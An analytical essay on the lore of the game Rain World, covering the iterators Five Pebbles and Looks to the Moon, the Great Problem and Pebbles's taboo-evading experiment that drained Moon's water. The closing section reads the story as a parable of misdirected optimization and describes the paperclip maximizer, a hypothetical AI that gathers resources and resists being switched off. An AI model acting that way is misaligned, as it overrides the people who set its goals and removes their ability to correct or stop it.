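# The Iterators of Rain World

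## The game, its vanished builders and how an iterator works

Rain World is a survival game that the independent studio Videocult released in March 2017. The player guides a slugcat, a small animal that is part cat and part slug, through the ruins of an industrial civilization whose people have disappeared. The largest things they left behind are the iterators, enormous thinking machines made partly of living tissue and built to find a way out of the endless cycle of death and rebirth that holds every creature in that world. The story centers on two of them, Five Pebbles and his neighbor Looks to the Moon. Five Pebbles still runs, though a disease is eating his structure. The player gradually learns that he is the reason Looks to the Moon lies half under water.

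### A rat in Manhattan

Videocult is two people, Joar Jakobsson and James Therrien. Jakobsson, a Swedish graphic designer, started the project alone in 2011 and did the art, design and programming. Therrien, a musician who uses the name James Primate, saw early images of the game on an internet forum in 2012 and sent Jakobsson twelve pieces of music unasked. He later designed levels and co-wrote the story. A Kickstarter campaign in 2014 covered some of the costs.

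Jakobsson was an exchange student in Seoul when he began the game. Its ruins are full of unexplained symbols, which glow over silos and at the gates between regions, and Heterotopias (2017) traced them to his experience of living in Seoul as a foreigner. He called the idea behind the world "the rat in Manhattan". He told Vice that a rat on the subway tracks knows about the danger of the train and the Cheetos on the track, but has no idea what the station is for or why anyone built it.

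The slugcat forages, hides from predators (or spears them, with luck), and has to reach a shelter with enough food in its belly before the rain comes, which is heavy enough to kill anything caught outside. The predators wander and hunt each other whether or not the player is there. In a PlayStation Blog post about *Rain World*, a developer described the slugcat as "a quite insignificant inhabitant" of a large food chain, and the other animals give it no special treatment.

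Reviewers in 2017 liked the art and animation but complained about the difficulty, checkpoints and controls. Later opinion was warmer, and Rock Paper Shotgun's *Rain World's Downpour DLC cements it as a fascinating and underrated beast* ranked the game among the most opaque and underappreciated of recent years. The audience also grew late. Akupara Games, which took over publishing in 2022, told Valentine (2026), in *After Years Of Legal Limbo, Brutal Indie Rain World Is Almost Free*, that the record for simultaneous players had risen from around 600 to 15,500 and that the game had sold 3.5 million copies since the takeover. But the median playing time is low, and a surprisingly large share of fans never play the game and instead learn the iterators' story by watching streamers.

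### How the story reaches the player

Players learn the story in pieces and out of order. A worm-like creature called an Overseer projects holograms that guide them first to Looks to the Moon and then to Five Pebbles. On that first visit, the player cannot understand what Moon says. Only Five Pebbles can give the player the "mark of communication", which makes both iterators and the ghosts called Echoes intelligible. When he gives it, he also offers a short explanation and some directions out of his structure. A second visit annoys him. On a third, he orders the slugcat to leave and kills it if it stays too long.

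Anyone who wants to know more therefore has to bring Moon pearls, data-storing beads scattered around the ruins, which she reads aloud. Videocult chose this arrangement partly because its budget paid for only so many illustrated story scenes and pearls were a cheaper way to tell the rest, according to Jeriaska's *Rain World Audio Design Stories*. Therrien explained there that the pearls' placement is partly random, so no player can find everything in one playthrough; the studio hoped that players would pool what they found and argue about it. Nobody at Videocult expected anyone to collect the full set, but quite a few people did, some over a thousand hours of play.

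Moon lost most of her memory when her structure collapsed. She doesn't read pearls out in full, but translates, paraphrases, comments and skips. One pearl, from the Shaded Citadel, holds the memories that a member of the vanished people wanted to leave behind, including "Watching dust suspended in a ray of sun", a very tasty meal and a victory in a debating contest. Moon reads a few entries, then apologizes to the "little creature" and stops, because the list runs to six hundred and twenty items. Much of what players know about the world's history comes from what this damaged machine chooses to read to an animal, and Five Pebbles, the other witness, has his own conduct to defend.

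### Two continuities

Some of the material that players now discuss came from outside Videocult. A few months after the first release, the programmer Andrew Marrero, known to fans as AndrewFM, began work on a modification called More Slugcats. By his count it took five years and some forty people. When Akupara Games was looking for new content in 2021, he sent a video synopsis of nearly three hours, and the modification became Downpour, the official expansion released in 2023. It adds five slugcats, with some campaigns set long before the original story and some long after. Marrero told Couture (2023), in *Channeling calm and creating new ways to play in Rain World*, that the team preferred to extend the world in time because making it larger risked bloat, and because the original plot clearly showed that the world had been through several catastrophes and had more ahead.

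It is unclear how far Downpour can be used as evidence about the original story. Rain World Wiki's *Lore of Rain World* describes it as an "official alternative universe" and leaves its history to a separate page. But Marrero, one of its makers, told Jeriaska that everything in it was "a very direct extension of what is already there", partly because fans picky about the lore would have objected to anything wilder. Lydia Esrig, who voiced Looks to the Moon in the original, also revised the dialogue for the expansion.

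These descriptions are compatible, because an expansion can stay close to its source and still invent. Downpour invents a good deal, often where the base game leaves a gap. Evidence about the original characters therefore has to come from the base game. Downpour's scenes are evidence about its own version of them and offer at most a well-informed guess about the originals. The second expansion, The Watcher (2025), does not appear to bear on the matter, since its description in Akupara Games' *Rain World* press kit promises unknown places and creatures but does not mention iterators.

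### The cycle, the urges and the Void Fluid

Death in Rain World is not final. A slugcat that dies wakes up in the last shelter where it slept, which in most games would be a convention that nobody inside the story notices. Here it is a law of nature, and Five Pebbles explains it to the slugcat as such: like every living thing, it is caught in a cycle of death and rebirth. (Players also use "cycle" for the stretch between one rain and the next, which can confuse newcomers.)

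The vanished people wanted to leave the cycle. Players call them the Ancients, a name the base game never uses for them. They wrote poetry, held debates and addressed each other with elaborate titles. Their monks taught that five natural urges tie a creature to the cycle, which players usually list as violence, reproduction, companionship, gluttony and self-preservation. Anyone who shed all five would leave the cycle for good, or, in the game's phrase, "cross themselves out". Players and wiki editors mostly call this ascension.

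It is unclear how far the monks were right. The slugcat needs a score called karma to pass the gates between regions, and must raise it to the top level to leave the cycle. But karma rises when the slugcat eats its fill and hibernates, and falls when it dies, which one would hardly expect from an ascetic doctrine. Downpour follows the teaching more closely. One of its slugcats, the Artificer, has been killing scavengers, the clever tool-using animals that roam the ruins. Five Pebbles finds that even he cannot raise its karma, because the killings bind it too tightly to the world.

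The Ancients then found a shortcut in the Void Sea, an ocean far below the ground filled with what they called Void Fluid. The fluid dissolves solid matter, can yield energy, and can take a living being immersed in it out of the cycle altogether. Rain World Wiki openly acknowledges that the physics is vague. Drilling deeper brings up purer fluid. Dissolving material below seems to go together with a fine dust that settles on the surface, though no text explains why, and the texts mention only a vacuum in connection with extracting energy. The consequences for the Ancients are clearer. Void Fluid set off a technological revolution and turned ascension from a lifelong discipline into something one could buy. Void Fluid baths grew cheaper over time, and the population probably shrank.

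The baths did not work for everyone. In parts of the ruins, the slugcat can meet Echoes, huge black figures with golden scales that hang curled in the air while the light dims and other creatures go limp. One is named Nineteen Spades, Endless Reflections, and a slugcat with the mark of communication can listen to them talk. The Rain World Wiki entry on Echoes presents their origin as fact. It describes an Echo as a being with too many vices that tried to ascend through Void Fluid and got stuck halfway, and Moon remarks that arrogant people ran the greatest risk. The wiki's general history holds that the game's texts heavily imply this link but never quite state it, since Moon is passing on horror stories that the Ancients told about people with large egos. The more cautious account seems better, although it would be strange for a game to include both the horror stories and the ghosts if they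 were unrelated.

Echoes, the people who failed to leave, also affect play by raising a slugcat's karma ceiling. A slugcat that starts with a ceiling of five gains two levels from the first Echo it meets and one from each of the next three, reaching the maximum of ten. Five Pebbles raises the ceiling to ten in a single visit, but a player who meets four Echoes can finish the game without ever meeting him.

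### An iterator as a machine

The iterators came out of the Void Fluid revolution, but they also relied on a separate and possibly older technology, the design of living things. The Ancients designed organisms for production, entertainment and many other jobs. Players know these as purposed organisms, and many of the animals now roaming the ruins descend from them. An iterator is also a purposed organism, but a vast one surrounded by a great deal of metal. Layers of microbes do most of its thinking. It served the society that built it in several ways, including by working on what the Ancients called the Great Problem, which was to find a way out of the cycle for every living thing.

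The player sees the inside of an iterator by climbing through Five Pebbles, the largest region of the base game, with 67 rooms across 187 screens. Rain World Wiki's *Five Pebbles (region)* describes a route that mostly has no gravity and is never reached by rain. The Recursive Transform Array is a set of dim halls with high-voltage condensers that kill on contact. The Memory Conflux is a grid of white, nearly identical chambers, some of them filled with tendrils, fronds and a red lattice that small white spiders tend. A slugcat that crashes into these growths breaks them apart, but they slowly re-form. Elsewhere, the Rot, the cancer-like growth that is consuming Five Pebbles, has taken over whole rooms, and the gravity flickers on and off.

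The last and smallest part is the General Systems Bus, where symbols play across the walls and glowing neuron flies dart about, carrying the iterator's memories. The chamber at its center holds the puppet, a small pink figure in an orange cloak that serves as the body through which Five Pebbles talks to visitors. A mechanical arm joins the puppet to the wall and moves it around the room. Five Pebbles is the whole building, so the slugcat has been crawling through him for some time before it meets the puppet. Players naturally think of the puppet as Five Pebbles, and for the purposes of conversation it is.

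An iterator needs clean water to run and gives off vapor, both in amounts that match its size. If the supply runs short, waste builds up inside instead of washing away. Taking an iterator's water is therefore an easy way to damage the machinery it thinks with, without touching it.

### From water to rain to rooftops

As the Ancients built more iterators, more water vapor rose into the sky and fell as rain, until the downpours were violent enough to scour the ground and make the surface uninhabitable. The Ancients then moved their cities to the tops of the iterators, the only place clear of the rain.

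The same process changed where the Ancients could build an iterator. Moon dates from the early period, when builders still had to consider where the water was. By the time they built Five Pebbles, the exhaust of many machines had spread water evenly across the land. There was enough groundwater for an iterator practically anywhere, and they put him much closer to Moon than was customary. Each new machine also made the ground around it more dangerous.

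This left the builders dependent on their own machines. The main text on this is a pearl that lies on the way to the Wall, the outer face of Five Pebbles's structure. The builders had made him as a tool for a religious and scientific purpose, but they now relied on him to support the city on his roof. They could not return to the surface below, and could have moved only to another iterator.

Downpour adds a detail about how the Ancients may have protected themselves. A drone that once served as a citizen's identification follows the Artificer, and according to Rain World Wiki's *Five Pebbles*, Five Pebbles cannot directly harm whoever holds it. He kills other slugcats that outstay their welcome. If he has the same restraint in the base game, no slugcat there can discover it.

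The expansion also uses the link between iterators and weather in campaigns set earlier and later than the base game. Marrero told Couture that the team set the Artificer's story early, when there was less water, partly because this slugcat explodes if it stays submerged. The Saint's campaign is set so far in the future that the iterators have fallen silent. Their heat no longer warms the land, and Jeriaska describes an ice age that has returned it to the desolate state it was in before the Ancients reshaped it. Videocult may not have planned this in 2017, but it follows readily from the base game's explanation of the rain.

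In the original story, the Ancients are gone, most likely because they chose to ascend on their own rather than wait for a solution for everyone. Five Pebbles is still running under their empty city, and the slugcat below has to reach its shelter before his exhaust comes back down as rain.

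## The Great Problem and what would count as solving it

Looks to the Moon explains that an iterator was supposed to send a signal called the triple affirmative if it ever solved the Great Problem. By sending it, the iterator affirms that it has found a solution, that the solution is portable, and that someone could build it and apply it generally. The original game gives no stricter definition of the task than these criteria for completing it.

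If the monks were right about the five urges, a few people had left the cycle through discipline alone long before anyone built an iterator, so in one sense a solution already existed. But a lifetime of renunciation helps only the person who goes through it. A portable solution would presumably be one that its discoverer could pass on to others. The game doesn't define "portable", and it may mean only that one iterator can transmit the solution to another, which would matter because iterators cannot move. Either meaning would exclude an escape that works only for whoever found it.

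The last affirmative requires both that someone can build the solution and that it works for everyone. Five Pebbles tells the slugcat that every living thing shares its predicament, from the microbes in his own machinery up to himself. A solution that released every person and every slugcat but not the microbes would therefore fail, at least in theory.

Fan references give different accounts of the task. According to Rain World Wiki's general history, the solution must apply to all living creatures. The wiki's article on Five Pebbles defines the problem as how to get out of the cycle without using Void Fluid. According to TV Tropes' *Timeline / Rain World*, a chronology compiled by fans, the builders hoped for a solution for all beings except the iterators.

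The first version fits the triple affirmative best. Leaving out the iterators makes little sense when they are partly alive and Pebbles counts himself among the trapped. The timeline's exclusion of them is also hard to reconcile with its later account of an iterator announcing a way for other iterators to ascend, which would solve the one case it had excluded. The wording about Void Fluid is harder to dismiss. If an iterator found a way to make Void Fluid release every creature safely, it would have solved the Great Problem according to the general history, but not according to the article on Five Pebbles. The triple affirmative doesn't restrict the means, so the general history is probably right and the other article has made the reason for the problem part of its definition.

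### Why Void Fluid was not enough

The builders already had a way out of the cycle of rebirth, which they sold as baths. It released one bather at a time and left some of them stranded as Echoes. It also required each bather to get into a bath. A person could decide to buy one, but a lizard could not, and collecting every microbe was impractical.

TV Tropes gives the builders a self-interested motive and a charitable one. They turned to iterators because they found it so hard to shed the urges, and when they left en masse they abandoned creatures they had hoped to take along. In the original game, Pebbles describes the project as charity, though with some bitterness. He says that the benefactors are gone, that the slugcat never knew it was to receive anything, and that he is the gift and did not volunteer. The charitable motive better explains why the project included animals, since people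 who wanted only an easier exit for themselves had no reason to include them. But the builders evidently were not very committed to it, because they left before the animals had a way out.

Pebbles then sends the slugcat to the Void Sea. He doesn't present this as the answer, though it may look as if he had one all along. He says that no definitive solution exists and that he cannot help the slugcat, and then mentions an older path, west and then down into the earth. The slugcat follows it, swims down into the sea and leaves the cycle.

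So a solution of a kind exists. The builders had shown that they could extract the fluid and make it available elsewhere, which meets the engineering requirement and partly meets the portability requirement. But the solution is not general, because the slugcat usually gets the karma it needs from an iterator who happens to be willing, and other animals get neither the karma nor the directions.

Even a flood of the fluid large enough to reach everybody would be a poor fit for "generally applicable", because it would reach creatures whether or not they were ready. If ego is what turns a bather into an Echo, the flood would release a great many creatures and strand an unknown number of others between this world and the next, perhaps permanently. There is also the question of whether the creatures would want it.

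### Handing over the striving

When Moon reads the jellyfish pearl, she says the builders gave the problem to machines instead of working on it themselves because they thought of striving as a vice.

There is some logic in giving the problem to a machine. If wanting things ties a creature to the world, then wanting very badly to leave the world is also a tie, and a person who spends a lifetime working on escape may be making their own escape less likely. A machine could obsess over escape on the builders' behalf while they cultivated detachment in their rooftop cities.

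The machines were alive and, by Pebbles's account, caught in the cycle like everything else. If striving binds whoever does it, the builders only moved the vice into beings who had no other occupation and could not give it up. The arrangement would be consistent if the builders thought iterators were mere tools, but then it is odd that they gave each one a name and a body to talk through. Building the iterators also took a huge amount of striving. Rain World Wiki calls the society "ambitious to a fault", which suggests that its people had not mastered their urges.

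Moon's explanation should be read with the usual caution about her memory and her habit of paraphrasing. She is also one of the machines in question, so she has an interest in the matter. But the idea fits the doctrine of the urges well, and it explains why the builders delegated the whole search instead of joining in, which the charitable motive does not.

### Bugs in a maze

Another iterator, Seven Red Suns, gives a less flattering account of the method in a private conversation with Five Pebbles, dated 1591.290, which Moon can read to the slugcat from a pearl. Pebbles says that he is tired of trying and angry with the builders for leaving the iterators behind, and that his anger makes him even less willing to solve their puzzle. Seven Red Suns compares the iterators to a handful of bugs left in a maze, where one will find the way out if they keep blundering about for long enough. According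 to Seven Red Suns, this is why the builders called them iterators, since to iterate is to do something over and over.

The argument is mathematically sound if its assumptions hold. If each attempt has the same small chance *p* of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. When *p* is one in a million, the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent after a million attempts and more than 99 percent after five million. The bugs can therefore succeed without insight, given enough time and a chance of success that does not shrink too fast.

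Pebbles objects that iterators die of old age. Seven Red Suns replies that this is all the more reason to work, and that nothing truly dies, since everything comes round again. Suns grants that tools and resources get worse, but says this is not a problem in theory, because even a very unlikely event will happen given enough time.

That last step is right only for some kinds of decay. Suppose the chance of success is one in a hundred during the first age of the world and halves in each age after that. The chances then add up to two in a hundred, so the probability of ever succeeding can't exceed 2 percent, however many ages the iterators get. If the chance falls more slowly, to one in two hundred in the second age, one in three hundred in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and success is again certain in the long run. The outcome therefore depends on how fast the machines are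 wearing out compared with how long they have, and the evidence on that is discouraging. When the slugcat arrives, Moon has already collapsed, and Pebbles tells it that his equipment is decaying all the time.

Rebirth doesn't save the argument either. An iterator that died might well return as something, but there is no sign in the conversation that it would return as an iterator, with its records intact and the same question to work on. A bug reborn outside the maze, or as a mouse, would not be continuing the search.

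The maze may also have no exit. If *p* is zero, even an infinite number of attempts will fail, and the bugs could never tell this from bad luck, because a million failures look much the same whether the maze has one well-hidden exit or none. Void Fluid gave the builders some grounds for hope by showing that a creature could leave the cycle, but it did not show that there was a way out for everyone.

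The comparison also leaves out most of what the triple affirmative requires. The experiment succeeds when one bug gets out, but the others are still inside and know only that one is missing. The Great Problem remains open unless the successful bug can tell them the route and the route works for all of them. The builders were also gone by then, so there might have been nobody left to build even a complete solution.

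Pebbles replies that he finds it hard to accept being a bug, but he doesn't dispute any of the argument. He is vain, but he has also noticed that the argument gives an individual iterator no reason to go on. It shows at most that the group will probably succeed. Almost every bug in the maze spends its whole life hitting walls, and the plan works just as well if he is one of them.

### Sliver of Straw

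An iterator named Sliver of Straw sent the triple affirmative, which no other iterator had ever broadcast. Afterward the others found her dead, and she had not passed on the solution. Her death was nearly as strange as the broadcast, because iterators do not die easily.

TV Tropes reports that Sliver of Straw announced a method by which other iterators could ascend. In Moon's broader version, the triple affirmative was a claim about the Great Problem, so the announcement applied to every living creature. The survivors argued about, among other things, whether it had anything special to do with iterators.

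The other iterators split into factions. Some thought that she had found a real solution and that it was dangerous enough to kill her. This accounts for both the signal and her death. It doesn't explain why she announced the solution without sending it, when she had just declared it portable, unless she died very quickly or was protecting the others from the same danger. Others thought that the signal was false. An iterator that was breaking down might well send a message it had no grounds for, and a single malfunction would then explain the signal, her death and the missing solution. But it would also mean that the only positive result in the iterators' history was meaningless.

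A third faction held that her death was the solution. Ordinary death leads straight back to life in this world, so these iterators had to believe that she had died in a way that took her out of the cycle. This is a weak reading of the signal, though it would appeal to a machine that was tired of its work and prevented by a taboo in its own cells from ending itself. A way for an iterator to cross itself out does nothing for a slugcat, and Sliver of Straw had affirmed that her solution was generally applicable. Anyone who takes her death as the answer must either show how it extends to everything else alive or concede that a third of her message was mistaken, in which case it is unclear why one should trust the rest.

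The iterators tried to settle the question by simulating Sliver of Straw, and ran simulations within the simulations, but learned nothing decisive. This was probably because they could build a model of her only from what they already knew, and they needed whatever she alone had known. If the simulated Sliver found a solution, they would have had one of their own and could have stopped arguing about hers, but if she found none, the model might simply have been inadequate.

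Fans tend to be more certain than the iterators were. TV Tropes mentions in passing that she terminated herself successfully, which assumes that she did it deliberately and comes close to the third faction's view. The original game supports neither point. It does establish that the signal alone could not show other iterators that the problem was solved. They needed a solution they could examine, but they had only the signal and her remains.

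### The Saint

Downpour goes further and lets the player act as something like a solution. Its chronologically last campaign follows a slugcat called the Saint, who wakes in the far future among snow and collapsed iterators. The Saint gains the power to ascend other beings by meeting the Echoes scattered across the ruins. This power works on animals and also on iterators, who could hardly have fit in the original game's Void Fluid baths.

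When the Saint itself goes down to leave the cycle, it arrives in Rubicon, a hellish region where the old depths used to be. It eventually finds the Void Sea, grows wings like an Echo's and wakes on the surface, back where it started. The wings and the waking fit two interpretations. TV Tropes interprets them as a sacrifice, in which the Saint turns away the Void Worm, the creature that normally carries others out of the cycle, and becomes an Echo on purpose so that it can repeat the journey for everybody else's benefit. A bleaker interpretation is that the Saint failed in the same way as other Echoes and can't leave the cycle.

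TV Tropes notes that some fans pair the Saint with Sliver of Straw and liken the Saint's attuned state to the triple affirmative. The comparison holds only for the first part of the affirmative, because the Saint has a method that works, and on a wider range of beings than anything before it. But the power belongs to one animal, which can't teach it or send it to anyone, and no engineer could build another Saint from a description. The Saint can also use it only on creatures it meets, one at a time, while a full solution would have to cover even microbes.

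Endless repetition might make up for that. If the beings the Saint releases stay gone and no new ones join the cycle, a Saint that never stops could in principle release all the others, much as the bugs would eventually cover the whole maze. If each awakening restores the world as it was, the Saint makes no progress. Even in the first case, the Saint itself remains. Downpour is a separate continuity, so none of this can show that the original iterators had missed an answer.

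The campaign shows that the triple affirmative omits consent, since an iterator could affirm all three parts of the signal without asking any creature whether it wants to ascend. TV Tropes describes the Saint as ascending creatures forcibly, and not every creature in Downpour wants to ascend. Pebbles opens a gate so that the Gourmand, another of the expansion's slugcats, can go home to its colony, and two of the original slugcats can end their story together at the family tree instead of in the Void Sea.

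## Five Pebbles's experiment and the collapse of Looks to the Moon

Five Pebbles eventually gave up on finding a way out for everyone and looked for one for himself. He couldn't destroy himself, because the builders had written a taboo against that into every cell of an iterator's organic parts. According to TV Tropes, the taboo would last until the iterators solved the Great Problem.

The builders added another taboo that stops an iterator from rewriting its own genome. Without it, an iterator might be expected to use its knowledge of biology to edit out the taboo against self-destruction, which it can't remove without changing its cells.

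TV Tropes calls Pebbles a death seeker, while Rain World Wiki describes him as trying to cross himself out entirely. The wiki's description fits better with the iterators' talk of personal ascension, and he would have come back from an ordinary death. He presumably shared the hope that some other iterators drew from Sliver of Straw's death.

### The gold pearl

The slugcat can find a gold pearl with illegal contents in Chimney Canopy, a region of tall smokestacks next to Pebbles's structure. When Moon reads the pearl, she finds instructions for getting around both taboos.

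The procedure starts with the iterator changing the temperature of neural tissue to scramble its genome. The iterator then searches the results for one exact genome. When it finds a match, it lets that tissue reproduce and rewrite the rest, until the taboo is gone from all of it. This seems to work as a loophole because the iterator never edits anything itself. Heat and cold change the genome at random, and the iterator only selects the tissue that then does the forbidden rewriting on its own.

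Almost every scramble will be useless, so the search is long, but running many attempts at once shortens it. Suppose, as an invented example, that one scramble in a million gives the right genome and that each takes an hour. A single vat of tissue would need a million hours on average, or about 114 years, while a thousand vats would need about a thousand hours, or six weeks. The expected number of scrambles is the same either way, and so is the total water used if each scramble takes a fixed amount. But the thousand vats use it a thousand times as fast, which matters a great deal to a neighbor drawing on the same groundwater.

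Moon warns that control gets exponentially harder. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each vat has a 99.9 percent chance of staying under control and the vats fail independently, the chance that all thousand stay under control is about 37 percent. With five thousand vats, it is below 1 percent. A single failure could be disastrous, because the procedure depends on tissue that copies itself and overwrites its neighbors, and such tissue with the wrong genome is more or less a cancer.

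### Four times the normal water

The iterators could talk over a network with public forums and private channels, which TV Tropes compares to Discord. Some of their conversations survive on pearls with two-number dates. The length of each unit is unclear, but the order of the conversations is clear enough.

Pebbles told Seven Red Suns that he was tired of trying. Almost sixty of the larger time units later, at 1650.787, a participant called Erratic Pulse argued for personal ascension. At 1650.800, another iterator, Chasing Wind, sent the group a warning. At 1654.110, Moon reported that Pebbles was using four times his normal amount of water.

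Moon, who depended on the same groundwater, tried to reach him and failed. At 1654.116, only six of the smaller units after her report, she forced a message through and ordered him to cut his consumption to one fifth of its current level. That would have brought him to 0.8 of his normal consumption, perhaps so that the groundwater could recover.

The order helped neither iterator. Rain World Wiki reports that Five Pebbles was enraged because Looks to the Moon had interrupted him at "the worst possible time", and that it was already too late to save her. Her structure eventually collapsed. By 1681.662, other iterators could see the Rot in Pebbles's structure.

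Pebbles tried to get rid of the growth by dropping infected material into the Garbage Wastes, a nearby region of junk and acid pits. The growth spread there, and he remained infested.

### What players have filled in

Most players would tell this as one story in which Pebbles posts as Erratic Pulse, follows the gold pearl's instructions, drains Moon's water and gets the Rot when she interrupts him. The base game supports it well, but several of the links are inferences.

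Pebbles is probably Erratic Pulse, though no text in the base game confirms it. He had already complained in private about the work and later tried to escape from it. The initials of the two names also differ by only one letter, which may be a deliberate hint. But other iterators were unhappy too. According to Rain World Wiki's article on Pebbles, failure at the Great Problem drove many of them to madness, and the argument over Sliver of Straw meant that iterators were already discussing whether one of them could escape alone. Little else in the story depends on who wrote the post, since Pebbles could have read it and agreed even if someone else wrote it.

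The link between Pebbles and the gold pearl is stronger. The wiki's article on him treats it as fact, but a footnote in its general history calls it partly conjecture and explains the reasoning. The pearl describes a risky process that needs many parallel runs, Pebbles's water use rose sharply, and something went wrong when Moon broke his concentration. The pearl's location near his structure also supports the link, as does the Rot, since runaway living tissue is what one would expect if this procedure failed. Another method might have left the same traces, but the base game offers no other candidate. It is less clear who wrote the instructions. Some players think that in the original story Pebbles wrote them himself.

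The two wiki articles also differ in how confidently they explain the Rot. The article on Pebbles states that the interruption turned his experiment into the Rot, while the general history says only that he was "likely distracted". The best evidence for the interruption is his own complaint about Moon's timing. He was best placed to know what the experiment was doing when her message arrived, but he also had a strong reason to blame someone else for spoiling it.

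The instructions were dangerous even without Moon's interruption. If control gets exponentially harder, an experiment large enough to quadruple an iterator's water use may have been close to failing anyway. The interruption and the experiment's existing risk could both have contributed to the failure, and it makes little sense to single out one as the real cause. The base game doesn't settle whether the experiment would have failed without the interruption. The long gap between Moon's order and the conversation about the visible Rot doesn't settle it either, because the growth could have started at the interruption and spread slowly, or started later.

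The cause of Moon's collapse is clearer. Pebbles took far more water than usual, and she collapsed because she had too little. This would have happened even if his experiment had succeeded.

### Seven Red Suns and the Spearmaster

Downpour fills several of these gaps, mostly through the Spearmaster, a slugcat that Seven Red Suns designed to survive long journeys as a messenger. The Spearmaster has no mouth. It grows spears from its tail and feeds by draining whatever it hits with them. Suns taught it sign language instead of giving it the mark of communication, so that they could hold a two-way conversation.

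The player controls the Spearmaster on its second trip to Pebbles. TV Tropes' character guide calls it heavily implied that the Spearmaster brought him the gold pearl on the first trip, while the site's timeline records this as an event. Either way, Suns becomes the source of the instructions, a considerable change to a character who, in the original conversation about the maze, told Pebbles to keep working. It also rules out the theory that Pebbles wrote the pearl, though only for Downpour.

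On the second trip, the Spearmaster carries a pearl inside its body with a message from Suns, who hopes to stop Pebbles from damaging Moon with his water use. Pebbles tears the pearl out of the Spearmaster's chest and reads it. He then kills the Overseer that has been following the Spearmaster and throws the Spearmaster and the pearl out of his chamber. If the Spearmaster comes back, he kills it at once.

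A player who visits Moon before Pebbles can hear Pebbles's reaction to the message. "Your benevolent charity is what got me here in the first place!" he tells the absent Suns. He complains that he is rotting because of Suns and Moon, and insists that he is not just another bug in a worthless maze, so he hasn't forgotten the comparison. He blames Suns for giving him the method and Moon for interrupting it, but doesn't mention his own decision to go ahead.

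The outburst also shows that the Rot began before Moon's collapse, because Pebbles is already rotting when Suns's message arrives and Moon is still standing. He therefore kept taking too much water after the experiment had gone wrong, when he still had time to spare her. He may have been using it to fight the growth, or he may not have given up.

In Downpour, Moon also forces calls through to Five Pebbles repeatedly. The base game mostly emphasizes one forced message, so it is easy to imagine that a single bad moment ruined everything. The repeated calls make it harder to see her as someone who interrupted once without knowing better, but also harder to accuse her of doing too little.

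After Pebbles throws the Spearmaster out, the Spearmaster carries the pearl to Moon in its hand because it has no mouth to store the pearl in. Moon replaces the pearl's message with her own and asks the Spearmaster to take it to the communications array in the Sky Islands. In this last broadcast, she tells the other iterators that she is about to collapse. Pebbles has meanwhile imposed a lockdown, and the others lose contact with both him and Moon.

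### Moon's share of the blame

No Significant Harassment, another iterator in the local group, thinks Moon's great fault was her kindness. TV Tropes extends this criticism, arguing that both she and Pebbles would have been better off if she had stepped in immediately, since she had the authority as the senior iterator to order him to stop and plenty of time to do it. Instead, she tried to reason with him and gave the order only when it was too late to save her but could still wreck his experiment.

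This has some merit, since an early order might have reached him before the delicate part of the experiment. But what is known of his temper suggests that he wouldn't have obeyed, since he answered her order with rage and Suns's message with violence. Even an early interruption might have done harm, depending on how long the experiment had been running and how soon it became unstable. Moon couldn't have known either if he wasn't answering her.

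The charge is even weaker in the base game, where only six of the smaller units separate Moon's report of Pebbles's water use from her forced message. If those units are days, she waited less than a week. It is also a little odd to hold her mainly responsible for not demanding her water back sooner, when Pebbles was the one taking it.

Suns's part in Downpour is harder to excuse. Suns gave a desperate friend a forbidden procedure that was known to be hard to control. Suns may well have acted out of compassion, and Pebbles's bitter phrase about charity suggests that he thought so too. But it is unclear in Downpour whether the procedure would have failed if everyone had left Pebbles alone. TV Tropes is also inconsistent on this, since its timeline traces the Rot to the instructions and doesn't mention Moon's call, while its character guide traces it to her order.

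### The Hunter and the Rivulet

Moon's collapse left her incapacitated until another slugcat, the Hunter, reached her. No Significant Harassment had sent the Hunter with a green neuron fly containing slag keys, a kind of restart code. The green fly revived her and activated four others nearby. These five are nearly all that remains of her mind. Each one she loses makes it harder for her to communicate, and with only one left she can't speak.

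The Hunter is dying too. It has twenty cycles, the periods between rains, before its body begins to fail. If it visits Pebbles, he can give it five more, but only once. TV Tropes interprets this as atonement, since he admits in his own way that he feels guilty about Moon. The base game attributed the Hunter's condition to a karmic imbalance. The Downpour expansion changes the cause to the Rot but never explains how the Hunter caught it. If Pebbles recognized his own disease in the Hunter, his help looks even more like an apology, but this reading applies only to the expansion.

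Downpour continues the repair in the Rivulet's campaign, set after the original story. The Rivulet is a fast slugcat with gills. It needs both its speed and its gills because the Rot has spread so far through Pebbles that he produces much more rain than before, and the dry spells between floods have become very short. He can no longer move around his chamber and passes the time listening to an audio pearl.

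Five Pebbles still has a power source called a rarefaction cell, and Moon needs one. The Torch describes how he asks the Rivulet, which he calls the "wet mouse", to go through his rotting structure, fetch his remaining cell and take it to Moon so that she can keep running for as long as possible.

The Rivulet swims through Moon's flooded structure and places the cell in a chamber called the Heart, where it provides emergency power. Moon regains limited control over her systems, adopts the slugcat and names it Ruffles. Pebbles's structure later gives way to the Rot, tears in half and falls onto the Shaded Citadel below. By the time the Saint finds him, he is barely responsive, much as Moon was at her weakest.

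## Is the story a parable of misdirected optimization?

Five Pebbles's story can be read as a parable of misdirected optimization, meaning the powerful pursuit of a goal that leaves out, or differs from, what the people who set it cared about. In Rain World, a people builds powerful machines and sets them a goal, the machines consume enormous resources, and ruin follows. The usual illustration of this danger in artificial intelligence is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only objective is to make as many paperclips as possible. The computer scientist Venkat Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, points out that such a machine need not hate anybody. It might still gather resources, resist being switched off and eventually turn everything people need into equipment for making paperclips.

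### Who reads it this way

Nobody seems to have published this reading at length, though fans have made scattered remarks that point toward it. TV Tropes lists Pebbles under "A.I. Is a Crapshoot", its label for stories in which a machine mind goes wrong. According to the entry, he drained the water to sustain his own facility, which caused the rain and nearly killed "Big Sister Moon". The entry mentions neither the Great Problem nor the experiment, so it includes no goal that could be misdirected. It also attributes the rain to Pebbles alone, although all the iterators produced it.

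A fan essay on the iterators' names, *A Story in Everything*, comes closer to this reading when it describes them as "programmed with one goal in mind". But it focuses on Pebbles's inability to die, which the writer connects with the Jewish custom of placing stones on graves. Other fans care more about what it is like to be an iterator. In the short story *Do Iterators Dream of Rotting Sheep?*, the builders expect their machines to have meaningful dreams, but the machines have only bored neurons firing.

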